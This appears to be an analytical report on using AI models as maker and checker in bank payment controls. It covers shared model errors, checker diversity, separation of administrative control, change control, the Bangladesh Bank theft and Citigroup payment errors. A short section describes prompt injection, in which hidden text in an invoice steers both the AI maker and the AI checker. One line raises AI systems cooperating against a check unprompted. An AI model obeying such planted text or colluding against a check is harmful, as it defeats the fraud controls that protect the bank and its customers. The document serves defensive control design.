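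Scores on multiple-choice exams also depend on habits unrelated to the subject. In 48 science questions with the right answers spread evenly over four positions, Ding found that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini chose option D only about 15 or 16% of the time. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, although the margin of error is wide with only 48 questions. If two models both avoid option D, they will share errors on an exam that they would not share when reading an invoice.

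Models still share failures when the answer options are removed. Chen asked models the same 79 science questions in both formats. There were ten questions that every model missed without options, and none with them. Some increase was likely because average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. A panel of five language models also marked the written answers, so the markers could have shared errors too. But Chen found a similar pattern in mathematics, where a program did the marking. All 67 models in a larger test missed the same 17 of 330 problems. They included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest models in any of these experiments.

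None of the experiments used payments, credit files or account changes. The CV test by Kim and colleagues is perhaps the most like office work, since the models had to compare one document with another. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. But the researchers measured errors against their own ratings, which were partly a matter of opinion. If they rated a CV too harshly, both models would appear to have overrated it.

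A bank can start measuring the errors that models share on its own documents before anyone has established the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave each model pairs of opposite claims, for example that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, and any other model that accepts both shares that error. A bank could do the same with "this account number matches the contract" and "this account number does not match the contract".

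The method gives only a minimum error rate. On three of the sets of claims, 8% to 37% of the claims two models jointly accepted were false, but contradictions could prove only 2% to 11% false. If the maker and the checker both trust the fraudulent email, they will consistently accept the wrong account number and reject the right one. Their answers will contain no contradiction, and the bank will discover the error only if someone checks the number against another source.

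## Using different models for maker and checker

An AI checker can differ from an AI maker in its instructions, model, supplier or method, or in the evidence it receives. "Model diversity" can mean any of these differences, but each guards against different mistakes.

### One altered invoice

Suppose a thief intercepts the genuine invoice for the bank's cash machines and changes only the account number. The supplier's name, the amount and the purchase order number are all correct. An AI maker reads the invoice without error and puts the thief's account number on the payment form. Whether the checker stops the payment depends on how it differs from the maker:

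| What differs | Shared mistakes it can remove | Shared mistakes it leaves | The altered invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions or role, same model | Skipped steps, misleading wording | Gaps in the model's knowledge | Probably passes |
| Model, same supplier | Some quirks of one model | Effects of similar training and design | Probably passes |
| Supplier | Some effects of one company's training | Mistakes common to most language models | Probably passes |
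| Method, such as a fixed rule or anomaly detector | Misreadings of language | Cases the method was not built for, wrong input data | Stops if the new number sets off an alarm |
| Evidence, such as a supplier record the maker cannot change | Errors that start in a false document | Errors in the record itself | Stops if the record is right |

A checker in any of the first three rows compares the form with the altered invoice and finds that they match. A more accurate model doesn't help, because it copies the thief's number more reliably. A different model might notice digits in a slightly different typeface, but a careful forger leaves few such traces.

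A fixed rule could reject any account number missing from the bank's approved supplier list. The list matters more here than the rule, because a language model that checked it would probably stop the payment too. If the maker can update the list from invoices, neither the rule nor the model will stop the payment. An anomaly detector, which flags payments unlike earlier ones, would flag this one because the supplier has never used the account. It would also flag payments to every supplier that really had changed banks, so someone would still have to phone the supplier to check.

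*Grading the Graders* (2026) argues that another language model's answer is external to the first model but not independent of it, because the two share sources of error. This applies to the altered invoice, but it is too strict as a general rule because some pairs of models share far fewer errors than others. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a paper on AI code review, cites a study in which different models voting on the same evidence approved 62.9% of risky proposals, while checks that used independent sources approved 22.9%. The study's 2,880 scenarios came from only 48 templates, so the figures may not apply to payments.

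The best choice also depends on what causes a bank's errors. Suppose an AI maker gets 100 payments wrong, 60 because it misread documents and 40 because the documents were false. A checker that uses another company's model and catches 80% of the misreadings but none of the false documents would stop 48 errors. A checker that uses the maker's own model might catch only 40% of the misreadings, but with a good supplier record it could also catch 90% of the false documents, stopping 60 errors. If 90 of the 100 errors were misreadings, the checker using the other company's model would stop 72 and the one using the maker's model would stop 45.

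### The same model in a new role

The easiest change is to give the model new instructions. In Ding's experiment, when GPT-4.1 mini gave the same answer to a science question at least 40 times out of 50, that answer was wrong 39% of the time. When the model was instructed to reason step by step, such answers were wrong 28% of the time.

In *Who Should Verify?*, Bui and Mai (2026) had one very small model answer 512 questions about tables of forecasts, and it got 154 right. The model then reviewed its answers in three different roles. The total rose to 168 when it was told to redo the calculation, 168 when told to check the definition of the statistic, and 175 when told to work row by row. The calculation role got more counts right and the definition role got more sums right, so a new role can change which mistakes a model catches, but most of the mistakes in this test remained.

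A checker that runs on the same model as the maker also has some advantages the maker lacked. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists a narrower task, the chance to look up a source for one doubtful claim, and stored checks that people wrote or the system learned from earlier failures. Of these, the lookup would help most with the altered invoice.

Using the same model as maker and checker is a weakness because a model tends to accept its own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked answers about medical images without being told which model had produced them. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how readily checkers accepted each model's errors.

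### Review by another supplier's model

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families on nine sets of problems. They measured a checker's gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share that were right before checking. If a maker gets 90% of payments right, and 96% of the payments its checker approves are right, the gain is 6 percentage points. Gains were smallest when a model checked itself and largest when the checker came from another family. A checker was more likely to accept a maker's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike.

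Newer models may gain little from checking themselves because they already do so while answering. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2% of answers from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Gains were larger in mathematics and logic than on questions of fact, because a mathematical or logical solution can be easier to check than to find. Who owns the account number on an invoice is a question of fact that more reasoning about the invoice won't answer.

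Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used material closer to office work, with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Opus together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference could be due to chance, so much of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than Opus. Song also could not check the records of the Opus reviews against the model's original output.

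Using a weaker model from a different supplier as the checker did not help. With the same instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash found an average of 24% of the planted errors per review, compared with 27% for Opus reviewing its own work and 40% for GPT-5.4. On this evidence, a bank should not replace a strong checker with a weak one just to have a second supplier.

Finding an error is useful only if somebody then corrects it. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model could revise its answer after a review. Reviews by the same model detected the most errors but did not make the final answers more accurate. Reviews by a cheaper model from another family improved accuracy the most. When the first model rejected its own answers, it left 41% of them unchanged, compared with 14% when the other model rejected them. If a bank returns rejected payments to an AI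 maker, the maker will probably resubmit some of them unchanged.

Another test found no clear benefit from switching to a checker from another supplier. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) added fixed rules and a language-model checker, Gemma-4-31B, to six AI agents that previously had only limits on their permissions. Serious errors fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, depending on which agent the researchers excluded. With rules alone, they fell by 2 to 3 points, which could be chance. When the researchers replaced Gemma with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the checker for two of the agents, Claude blocked about half as many actions and serious errors did not fall. One of those two agents was also Gemma, and changing its checker made no clear difference.

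### Votes and debates

In other experiments, several models answer a question and then vote, or debate it over several rounds. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that a mixed group of eight agents beat the best single-model group by up to 14 percentage points on formal logic.

Mixing models can also reduce accuracy. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), ten Qwen agents scored 58.8% on hard arithmetic problems after a debate, while a team of five Qwen and five Llama agents scored 33.7%. The mixed team did about as badly when its agents corrected their own work without debating, so much of the drop was probably because Llama was the weaker model. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that mixed groups of small models occasionally beat the best single-model group but usually did not. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) found that combining several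 answers from one strong model often beat combining answers from different models, particularly when the models varied in quality.

*When Agents Disagree* (2026) offers a plausible explanation for the conflict. A varied group produces more good answers to choose from, but also more bad ones, so variety helps only if whatever makes the final choice is good enough at telling them apart.

A weaker model does less harm in a four-eyes control than in a system where models vote or debate, because maker and checker must both approve a payment. A weak checker can't release a payment that a strong maker rejects. It can only fail to stop a bad payment or hold up a good one. The bank would lose this protection if it let the two systems discuss a disputed payment until they agreed, because the weaker system could then persuade the stronger one to drop a correct objection.

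### Checking without seeing the maker's answer

In blind re-performance, the bank gives the checker the invoice, the purchase order and the supplier record but withholds the payment form and the maker's explanation. The system saves the checker's answer before ordinary software compares it with the form field by field, so the checker can't change its answer to match the form.

The reason for hiding the explanation is that it can persuade a checker to accept a wrong answer. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had models judge the answers that Qwen3-8B gave to 500 factual questions, only 23% of which were right. Each judge saw the answers once alone and once with Qwen's reasoning. The shares below follow from their results:

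| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: alone | Wrong answers accepted: with reasoning | Right answers rejected: alone | Right answers rejected: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The reasoning badly misled the weakest of these judges. It helped Claude find errors, but Claude also began to reject nearly half of the right answers. When the reasoning came from the more capable DeepSeek-V3.1, every judge, including the strong ones, accepted more answers.

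The judges' verdicts also depended on how smoothly the reasoning read. Tu and colleagues added four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, to the start of the reasoning. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18%, though the answers had not changed. With the same statements at the end, it fell only to 39%. The judges had to give a verdict without reasoning first, so the effects might be smaller at a bank that lets its checker reason before deciding.

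Bui and Mai found that seeing a draft can help one checker and harm another. Haiku-5-5 answered 786 of 1,000 exam questions correctly. Haiku-4-5 and GPT-5.4-mini each got 803 right when they worked alone. The two then reviewed Haiku-5-5's answers and justifications. GPT-5.4-mini corrected 93 errors but made 66 right answers wrong, which left 813 correct. Haiku-4-5 corrected 98 but made 122 right answers wrong, which left 762 correct, fewer than without review. The reviewer from the same supplier as Haiku-5-5 did worse, but a single comparison can't establish that the supplier was the reason.

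A bank could run the blind check first and have a reviewer, preferably a person, read the maker's explanation only when the answers differ. But hiding the form won't help with the altered invoice, because both systems will still copy the thief's account number.

### What a second supplier costs

Using a second supplier adds another contract, security review and stream of model updates to test. The bank also can't reuse its old test results for the new checker. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) applied one method of estimating a checker's error rates to several model families. For Qwen models, the method underestimated the share of bad work the checker accepted by 16 to 31 percentage points. For another family, it underestimated how often the checker rejected good work.

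A checker could reject a lot of good work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models reviewed code, half of which was wrong. Seven of them, including four Claude models, accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong code. The other three, all from OpenAI, rejected 41 to 58% of the correct code. None of the ten separated good code from bad well enough to serve as the check with the information it had. Changing supplier in this test mostly changed how often the reviewer rejected code. A checker that rejected 41% of sound payments would send 1,640 out of 4,000 back to staff every day.

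Some false alarms come from gaps in the checker's training. Song attributed about 9% of the outside reviewers' false alarms to the reviewer's training, and in most of these the reviewer flagged a real tool or feature as non-existent. A payments checker might similarly flag a real supplier or bank that was founded after its training ended.

Staff must then decide which disagreements to examine first. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measured how well different signals predict whether an answer is right, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Mistral-7B checked the much weaker OLMo-7B, the best signal from Mistral scored 0.88 and OLMo's own uncertainty scored 0.77. When Llama-3-8B checked Mistral, which was about equally accurate, the best signal from Llama scored 0.75 and Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.85. This suggests that when the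 two models are equally good, the maker's uncertainty may be a better guide than the checker's signals.

Connecting two companies' systems also creates new ways to fail. Fourteen of Song's 540 outside reviews crashed, timed out or returned unreadable output, and the original scoring counted them as finding nothing wrong. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) found a fault that let a cancelled review count as completed. In a bank, either fault could release an unchecked payment, so the system should hold every payment until it receives a valid approval.

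### When many banks buy from the same few suppliers

A bank that wants two strong and dissimilar models has few to choose from. In its June draft, the FSB says providers of cloud services, hardware and foundation models are often highly concentrated, and some companies operate at several levels of the supply chain. Two checking products sold under different brands may run on the same foundation model, so the bank should ask about this before paying for both. Even two different models may depend on the same cloud provider, and if that provider fails, both maker and checker will stop.

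The FSB also worries that if many firms rely on common models, data or infrastructure, they may all react in the same way, which could worsen herding and market stress. That concern fits trading and lending better than invoice checks, but an altered invoice that gets past one bank's pair of models would probably get past every bank that uses the same pair.

A simulation by Kim and colleagues suggests that banks could still reject the same payments even if they chose different models. In the simulation, up to 20 firms ranked the same job applicants, and each interviewed its top quarter. If the firms' rankings were unrelated, the chance that all 20 would reject a given applicant would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. All the firms used the same job description, which makes their choices more alike than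 in a real market. Similarly, many banks could hold up a small supplier's payments because its invoices are unusual, even if they are genuine.

If banks all conclude that the same two models are the strongest pair, they can therefore become more alike by each choosing what is best for itself. Separate evidence has less of this drawback, because each bank keeps its own supplier records and makes its own telephone calls.

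### Measuring diversity inside a bank

A bank can test how much a different checker would help before it buys one. It could start with payments that audits, reconciliation or suppliers' complaints later proved wrong. Staff would restore the documents as they stood at the time and run them through the AI maker and each candidate checker. These cases are realistic, but they leave out errors that nobody discovered, which may be the ones maker and checker are most likely to share.

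The bank can fill part of the gap by planting errors, as an auditor would. It should put some only on the payment form and others in the invoice itself. A checker that catches only the first kind is comparing the documents with each other without consulting outside evidence.

Suppose the maker misses 60 of 300 planted errors, and each of three candidate checkers also misses 60. A test of each checker alone would rate them equally. But of the 60 errors the maker missed, the maker's own model with new instructions might miss 45, a different developer's model 33, and the maker's model with access to the supplier record 12. Chance alone would produce an overlap of 12 (60 × 60 ÷ 300), so on these cases the last checker's misses are unrelated to the maker's. The bank should also count how many sound payments each checker blocks, or it may choose one that merely blocks more payments overall.

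A bank testing a different model as the checker should also run the maker's own model twice as a baseline. *We Fixed the Scorer First* compared two model families' findings on the same code but had no repeat run within a family, so it could not separate the effect of a different family from ordinary variation between runs. Song did include repeat runs and found a real but modest difference. Two reviews by Opus shared 52% of their combined correct findings, while a review by Opus and one by an outside model shared 37 to 46%.

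Bui and Mai show how to save some of the staff time spent establishing the right answers. To choose between checkers, a bank needs right answers only for the cases on which they disagree. In a test with 700 exam questions, Bui and Mai's method chose among three reviewers and no review. On average, it needed the right answers to about 223 questions to find an option that gave at most seven fewer correct answers than the best.

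A bank that wants to know how many errors get through also needs to check cases on which the two systems agree. Bui and Mai compared two methods of taking a figure from each of 48 AI-written reports on electricity demand in Singapore. The methods gave different figures for only five reports, and both were wrong in all five. They agreed on the other 43, but both were wrong in 35 of those. Staff who investigated only the disagreements would have found 5 of the 40 faulty reports. A bank should therefore also verify a random sample of the payments that its maker and checker agree on, using records that neither system supplied.

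## Who controls the checker

Even if a bank chooses a maker and a checker that rarely make the same mistake, one person might still be able to decide what both of them approve. The control's second purpose is to keep anyone from moving money alone, so the bank also has to look at who can change the two systems.

### What has to be separate

Two systems are under separate control if no single person can get a payment through both without someone else's consent. Indirect routes count, so an administrator should be treated as having access to the checker if she can reset the password of a colleague who has access or can grant herself new permissions.

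Two clerks are separate people whatever the bank does, although they may share a boss or a friendship. Two AI systems start without that separation, so the bank has to create it in several places:

| What must be separate | What one person could do without the separation |
|---|---|
| Credentials (the logins and keys each system uses) | Enter a payment as the maker and release it as the checker |
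| Instructions | Tell the maker to pay a false account and the checker to accept it |
| Configuration rights over limits, thresholds and data sources | Raise the checker's limit, or connect it to a doctored supplier list |
| Logs | Delete the record of a change or a payment |
| Owning team | Order the staff of both systems to make the changes |
| Power to change model versions | Return both systems to versions that miss a known type of forgery |

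Limiting what each system may do does not ensure that different people control the maker and the checker. The FSB's June draft recommends "least privilege", which means giving agents only the permissions their tasks require. JPMorgan Chase lists this among its own practices, along with a defined identity and delegated authority for agents. A bank could follow this advice, with a maker that can only enter payments and a checker that can only approve them, and still let one administrator control both.

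FStech's *FSB urges financial institutions to impose strict controls on AI deployment* quotes the FSB's warning that an agent with a minor task may still have access to important systems or sensitive data. An agent assigned only to tidy up addresses in the supplier list might also be able to change the account number that the checker relies on.

The FSB advises firms to have a deployed AI system monitored by staff who took no part in designing or developing it, because they will be more objective. If a separate team runs the checker, the payments department also can't tell that team to relax a rule. The two teams will still share a boss, even if only the chief executive. That is tolerable if the boss can only give orders, because she needs two people to carry them out, and either may refuse or report her. If she also has administrator rights over both the payment system and the checker, she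 can act alone.

### One administrator and two approvals

Suppose the maker and checker run on models from different companies and have never made the same mistake in a test, but one administrator maintains both. She invents a supplier, adds it to the list the maker pays from, and changes the checker's instructions so it accepts the supplier's invoices. The maker submits a payment, the checker approves it, and the log shows that two different systems agreed to it.

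The difference between the models gave no protection, because both followed their instructions and neither made a mistake. A low correlation between their accidental errors doesn't help when one person chooses both outcomes. This can happen even with an honest administrator if a thief steals her login.

The bank can greatly reduce this risk by dividing editing rights among its administrators. Suppose it has six, and each has a 0.5% chance in any year of turning dishonest or losing a login to a thief. If all six can edit both the maker and the checker, the chance that at least one becomes a threat is 1 − 0.995⁶, or about 3%. If three can edit only the maker and three only the checker, an attack requires someone from each group, and the chance of that is (1 − 0.995³)², or about 0.02%, if the events are independent.

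The administrators of the maker and the checker may not be independent of each other, because one fraudulent email to the whole IT department could deceive both, much as one misleading invoice can fool two models.

### The same weakness in today's payment software

Defenders of AI checkers can reply that human approval also depends on software. Whoever administers the payment software could create a fake employee to act as checker or let makers approve their own payments. People don't generally conclude from this that four-eyes controls between humans are worthless.

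The reply is right that a bank can't protect a control from everyone who runs its software. It also reasonably suggests that a bank should protect its AI checker at least as well as its payment software. But tampering with an AI checker is harder to notice. If an administrator lets makers approve their own payments, the log shows the same name for maker and checker, but if she changes a sentence in the AI checker's instructions, it shows an ordinary approval by the usual checker.

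An examiner can also see quickly whether a permission is on or off, but the effect of one sentence in several pages of instructions may not be obvious. Staff have legitimate reasons to edit those instructions often, such as reducing false alarms, so another edit attracts little attention. By editing them, an administrator can change how the AI assesses an invoice, which she can't do to a human checker even though she can remove his permissions.

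#### What change control adds

Under change control, one person proposes a change to a system, another reviews it, somebody tests it, and the system keeps a record. In effect, the bank applies the four-eyes principle to system changes as well as payments. In the example above, the administrator could still write the new instruction, but it would not take effect until a colleague had approved it.

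Having two engineers review each change to the checker makes good use of people's time. A bank that makes 4,000 payments a day might change its checker 20 times a month, and two engineers can examine 20 changes far more carefully than clerks can examine every payment. Corrupting the checker then takes two people, but the review doesn't meet a rule that requires a second person for each payment.

The procedure has to cover everything in the table, including permissions and connections to supplier records. It must also cover changes to its own rules, or an administrator could turn off the review, make a change and turn the review back on. Somebody always holds the highest level of access, so the bank can put that access under joint custody, with two employees each holding part of the credential.

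The change that goes live also has to be the one that was reviewed. Software can calculate a digital fingerprint of the approved instructions and settings, a short code that changes if anyone alters a character. The payment system, run by a third team, would refuse approvals from a checker whose fingerprint doesn't match. This works less well for a model that a supplier hosts, because the bank may have to rely on the supplier to say which version is running.

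Most organisations allow emergency changes without the full procedure, which an attacker could exploit by inventing an emergency. While such a change is in force, the bank could send payments to human checkers.

### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016, thieves tried to take nearly $1 billion from the account that Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, held at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They got away with about $81 million. An FBI affidavit published by the U.S. Department of Justice describes how they did it. U.S. prosecutors charged Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, over this and other attacks (U.S. Department of Justice, *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*).

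In January 2015 the attackers emailed bank employees, posing as a job applicant with a link to a CV. At least three of the bank's computers tried to download the file. By March the attackers had a hidden way into the bank's network. In January 2016 they reached the computer that handled the bank's messages on SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. They tried to log in there at least four times. In one attempt they used the name of a South American currency exchange that they were also attacking, probably because they had mixed up their targets.

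According to the affidavit, access to a bank's SWIFT computer let the attackers impersonate employees authorized to create and send messages. Richard Dzina, an executive at the New York Fed, also said that the hackers had valid credentials, according to Fortune's *Bangladesh Police Blame SWIFT for Mistakes That Allowed $81 Million Bank Heist* (2016). If a bank has one employee create a message and another release it, an attacker with both logins can do both steps, and the records will show two employees even though neither has seen the payment.

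Banks usually keep a printed or PDF confirmation of each SWIFT message and a copy in a database. According to the affidavit, the attackers' software also disrupted both records and then deleted traces of its activity. A bank that keeps its AI checker's logs where an intruder in the payment network can edit them would be exposed to the same tampering.

Bangladesh Bank's *Complaint* (2019), from its lawsuit against a Philippine bank that received the money, adds that the thieves sent the orders after business hours at the start of the Bangladeshi weekend. ISACA's *Lessons Learned From the Bangladesh Bank Heist* recounts that staff in New York became suspicious and tried to contact Bangladesh Bank but got no answer. When Bangladesh Bank sent its own queries, it was the weekend in New York.

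An AI checker would have been running that weekend. But if it had run on the same network, attackers who had been inside for almost a year might have stolen its credentials or changed its instructions as well. It would have helped more on a separate network, with its own administrators and the power to hold messages.

The checks that worked were outside Bangladesh Bank. Most of the transfers never went through. A bank in Sri Lanka stopped another 20 million dollars because of irregularities, even though the thieves could produce a valid message from Bangladesh Bank.

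Investigators have disagreed about who was to blame. Bangladeshi police told Reuters that SWIFT's technicians had left the message system exposed when they connected it to a new payment system about three months before the theft. The police said the message system shared a network with some 5,000 other computers and could be accessed remotely with a simple password. They gave no evidence, Reuters could not verify the account, and SWIFT declined to comment. The attackers were in the bank's network by March 2015, well before that work, so it can't explain the original break-in, though it might have made the last step easier. If the police were right, a change to one system can weaken the approvals in another, and whoever reviews a change should look for that.

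A Bangladeshi investigator later alleged that some of the central bank's officials had deliberately exposed its systems (Fortune, 2016). Whether or not this is true, separate logins give little protection against an insider who can open the network that holds all of them.

The FSB's draft recommends defences such as isolating the most valuable systems from the rest of the network and using login methods that resist fraudulent emails. An AI checker and the people who administer it need both.

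### Bribes, hidden text and updates

A thief can't bribe or threaten an AI checker, and it doesn't tire, but the thief can still bribe or threaten its administrators.

Corrupting an administrator can also achieve more than corrupting a clerk. If a bank has 30 human checkers and assigns payments to them at random, a maker who has bribed one of them has a 1 in 30 chance of getting that person for a given payment. Someone who controls the AI checker controls the check on every payment it reviews. Replacing 30 clerks with one system therefore leaves fewer people for a thief to corrupt, but makes each of them more useful to the thief, so change control matters more.

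#### Text that addresses the machine

A language model reads both its instructions and the documents it is checking as text, and it can't always tell them apart. An invoice may contain wording that the model treats as an instruction, possibly in a form that a human reader wouldn't notice. Security specialists call this prompt injection. People can also be manipulated through documents, as the fake job applications in Bangladesh show, but not by text they can't see.

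Prompt injection is especially serious under arrangement C, where AI systems fill both roles and read the same invoice. Hidden text in that invoice might influence both systems, so an outsider with no login could affect both approvals. Models from different suppliers may react differently, but the bank can't count on that. Under arrangement A, the maker is a person whom hidden text would not affect, but a dishonest maker could submit such an invoice herself to get it past the AI checker.

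The FSB lists defences including filters that help block such attacks, tools that detect unusual behaviour, and tests in which staff attack the system. It recommends several layers of defence because advanced AI can sometimes defeat one, such as detection.

A bank can also limit what the checker reads. If the checker receives only the supplier's name, the amount and the account number, and compares them with the purchase order and the supplier record, free text in the invoice can't reach it directly. But the checker then can't catch a maker that misread the invoice. For a large payment, the bank could require approval from two checks, one that reads the invoice and one that doesn't. A fixed limit outside both systems would also cap the loss if the manipulation succeeded.

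Separate administrators and clean documents would not rule out AI systems cooperating against a check without anyone telling them to.

#### One update for both systems

If the maker and checker use the same supplier's model, the supplier can change both at once. An update intended only to make the model more helpful may also make it more likely to accept a customer's explanation for a changed account number, which would make both the maker and the checker easier to fool. The bank's change control will not detect the update, because nobody at the bank has changed anything.

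A dishonest employee at the supplier, or an attacker who had broken into it, could in principle do this deliberately. The bank would still have separate teams and logins, but one outside party would control both systems. Using a second supplier removes that route, unless both products run on the same underlying model.

A bank with only one supplier can ask for fixed versions and update the maker a few weeks before the checker. During those weeks, the checker still runs the version the bank tested, and staff can watch for changes in what the maker submits. This works only while the supplier keeps the old version available.

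## How human and AI checkers compare

A bank considering replacing its checkers with an AI system should compare the system with those checkers, who also make mistakes. Two failures at Citigroup became public in unusual detail. In one, three people approved a wrong payment, and in the other, two missed an implausibly large one.

### Three approvals for the Revlon payment

In August 2020, Citibank was handling payments to lenders on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It meant to send them about $8 million in interest, but it also sent about $894 million of its own money, the full principal that Revlon still owed. According to the law firm Cadwalader's *Second Circuit Rules in Favor of Citibank in Accidental $500m Transfer*, staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then direct the principal to an internal account so that it would not leave the bank.

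According to the trial court, the maker, who worked in India for the outsourcing company Wipro, entered the internal account only in the field labelled "principal", although the software's instructions required it in three fields. The checker, also at Wipro, thought the entry was right and emailed a Citi manager in Delaware for final approval, noting that the principal was going to the internal account. The manager replied that it looked good. Before the release, the software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but the warning did not give the amount. It looked normal because the interest was supposed to leave.

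All three believed that one field was enough, so the second and third reviews added almost nothing, and a fourth colleague with the same belief would not have helped. The note may have made things worse, because it gave the manager the conclusion he was supposed to check.

Staff noticed the mistake the next day. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million. The loan had been trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, so the lenders had a strong reason to keep a full repayment. An appeals court ruled for Citibank in 2022. Law360's case page, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020), lists settlements with all ten lenders that December.

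An AI checker that had the software's instructions might well have noticed the two empty fields. If the bank had based the checker's instructions on what its staff believed, the checker would probably have approved the payment too. A fixed rule that rejected the entry unless all three fields matched would have been simpler than either AI checker.

### An 81-trillion-dollar credit

The second failure involved four payments totalling 280 dollars to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. Gandel and Franklin (2025) report in *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’* that a sanctions screen blocked the payments in March 2024. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in its systems. The technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen, where the amount field already contained 15 zeros. The employee needed to delete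 the zeros but didn't, so in April the bank credited the customer with 81 trillion dollars.

A second employee had checked the entry and missed the error. Gandel and Franklin don't describe what that employee saw, so it is unclear whether the extra digits were plainly visible or hard to read on the bank's "cumbersome" system. A third employee caught the error 90 minutes after the bank posted the payment, and the bank reversed it several hours later. No money left Citigroup, and the bank said its other controls would have stopped any from leaving.

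The third employee caught the error by looking at different evidence and noticing that the bank's account balances were wrong. Software could have caught it even more easily, since $81 trillion is many times Citigroup's total assets and any sensible limit would have blocked it. The Revlon payment was harder to catch with a limit, because a bank that handles large loans sometimes sends $900 million.

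Citigroup had ten near misses of a billion dollars or more in 2024, down from 13 the year before. Former regulators and risk managers told Gandel and Franklin that such large near misses were unusual. These counts don't give a miss rate for human checkers, because nobody outside the bank knows how many errors the checkers caught.

### Double-checking in hospitals

Hospital studies provide better evidence, because researchers have planted errors and counted how many a second person finds. In an independent check, which is a form of blind re-performance, the second nurse works from the original order. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second the expected answer, for instance by holding up a syringe and asking her to confirm that it contains five units of insulin.

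ISMP's *Independent Double Checks*, a guide from the American Institute for Safe Medication Practices, brings together studies with very different results:

| What the checkers had to find | Share of errors found |
|---|---|
| Pharmacy dispensing errors, with an independent check | 95% |
| Wrong vial | 100% with two nurses, 54% with one |
| Wrong dose for the patient's weight | 33% with two nurses, 9% with one |
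| Wrong patient, with a checklist that did not mention identity | 15% |
| Wrong patient, with a checklist that did | 80% |

*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) is the source of the vial and dose results. Two nurses did better than one, but 14 of the 21 pairs still missed the wrong dose. The checklist results suggest that telling a checker exactly what to compare can matter more than adding another checker. A bank could apply this to its human checkers immediately by asking them to confirm the account number against the contract rather than to "review the payment".

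ISMP also warns that even an independent check is less likely to catch errors with a shared cause, such as a badly designed label. The Revlon error had a shared cause, because the confusing software misled everyone who used it.

Many checks that hospitals call independent are not. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, describes observations at a hospital where more than 90% of doses that required a double check got one, but only about 1% got a fully independent one. In almost all the rest, the second nurse was primed, meaning that the first nurse had shared information that could influence the check. Nurses made errors in 72 of every 100 double-checked doses and 71 of every 100 doses that were not double-checked. The observers saw too few independent checks to judge whether those reduced errors.

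*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes how this happened among nurses observed at work. The hospital required two signatures, and nurses who were short of time supplied them through primed checks, which the paper calls "performative at best". One nurse asked why she should repeat the whole process when the dose had been right on Wednesday and was still right today.

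A randomised trial has since tested independent checks directly, using simulations in which 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared doses that contained planted errors. Nurses working alone found 66% of the errors, while pairs who checked independently found 78%. If the two nurses' misses had been unrelated, pairs would have found about 89% (1 − 0.337²), so the second nurse added about half the improvement expected in that case.

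Pairing also helped only the experienced nurses, who found 63% of errors alone and 83% in pairs. Among nurses with less than five years' experience, pairs found 67% and single nurses 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. These nurses found noticeably fewer errors as the first of two checkers than when they worked alone, probably because they expected the second nurse to catch what they missed. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, an earlier review of 13 studies, found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking works better than single checking.

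The difference between primed and independent checks probably applies to banks too, though these percentages don't, because giving a child a drug differs from paying an invoice. Ordinary four-eyes approval is a primed check by design, because the checker sees the maker's form before deciding. A bank that replaces such a check with an AI system may therefore give up less protection than it thinks.

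### People who approve AI output

Under arrangements B and D, a person makes the final decision on work that an AI system has prepared or already examined. If the AI is nearly always right, that person gets little practice at finding errors and has little reason to expect them. Crosman (2026) reports in *Another potential AI problem* that bank leaders are starting to worry about this, which specialists call automation complacency.

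*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people doing programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced a silent defect, one with no outward sign. Participants who missed the silent defects were often very confident. Some ran general checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of it and misread it. A forged invoice is also a silent defect, because the payment form looks finished and correct.

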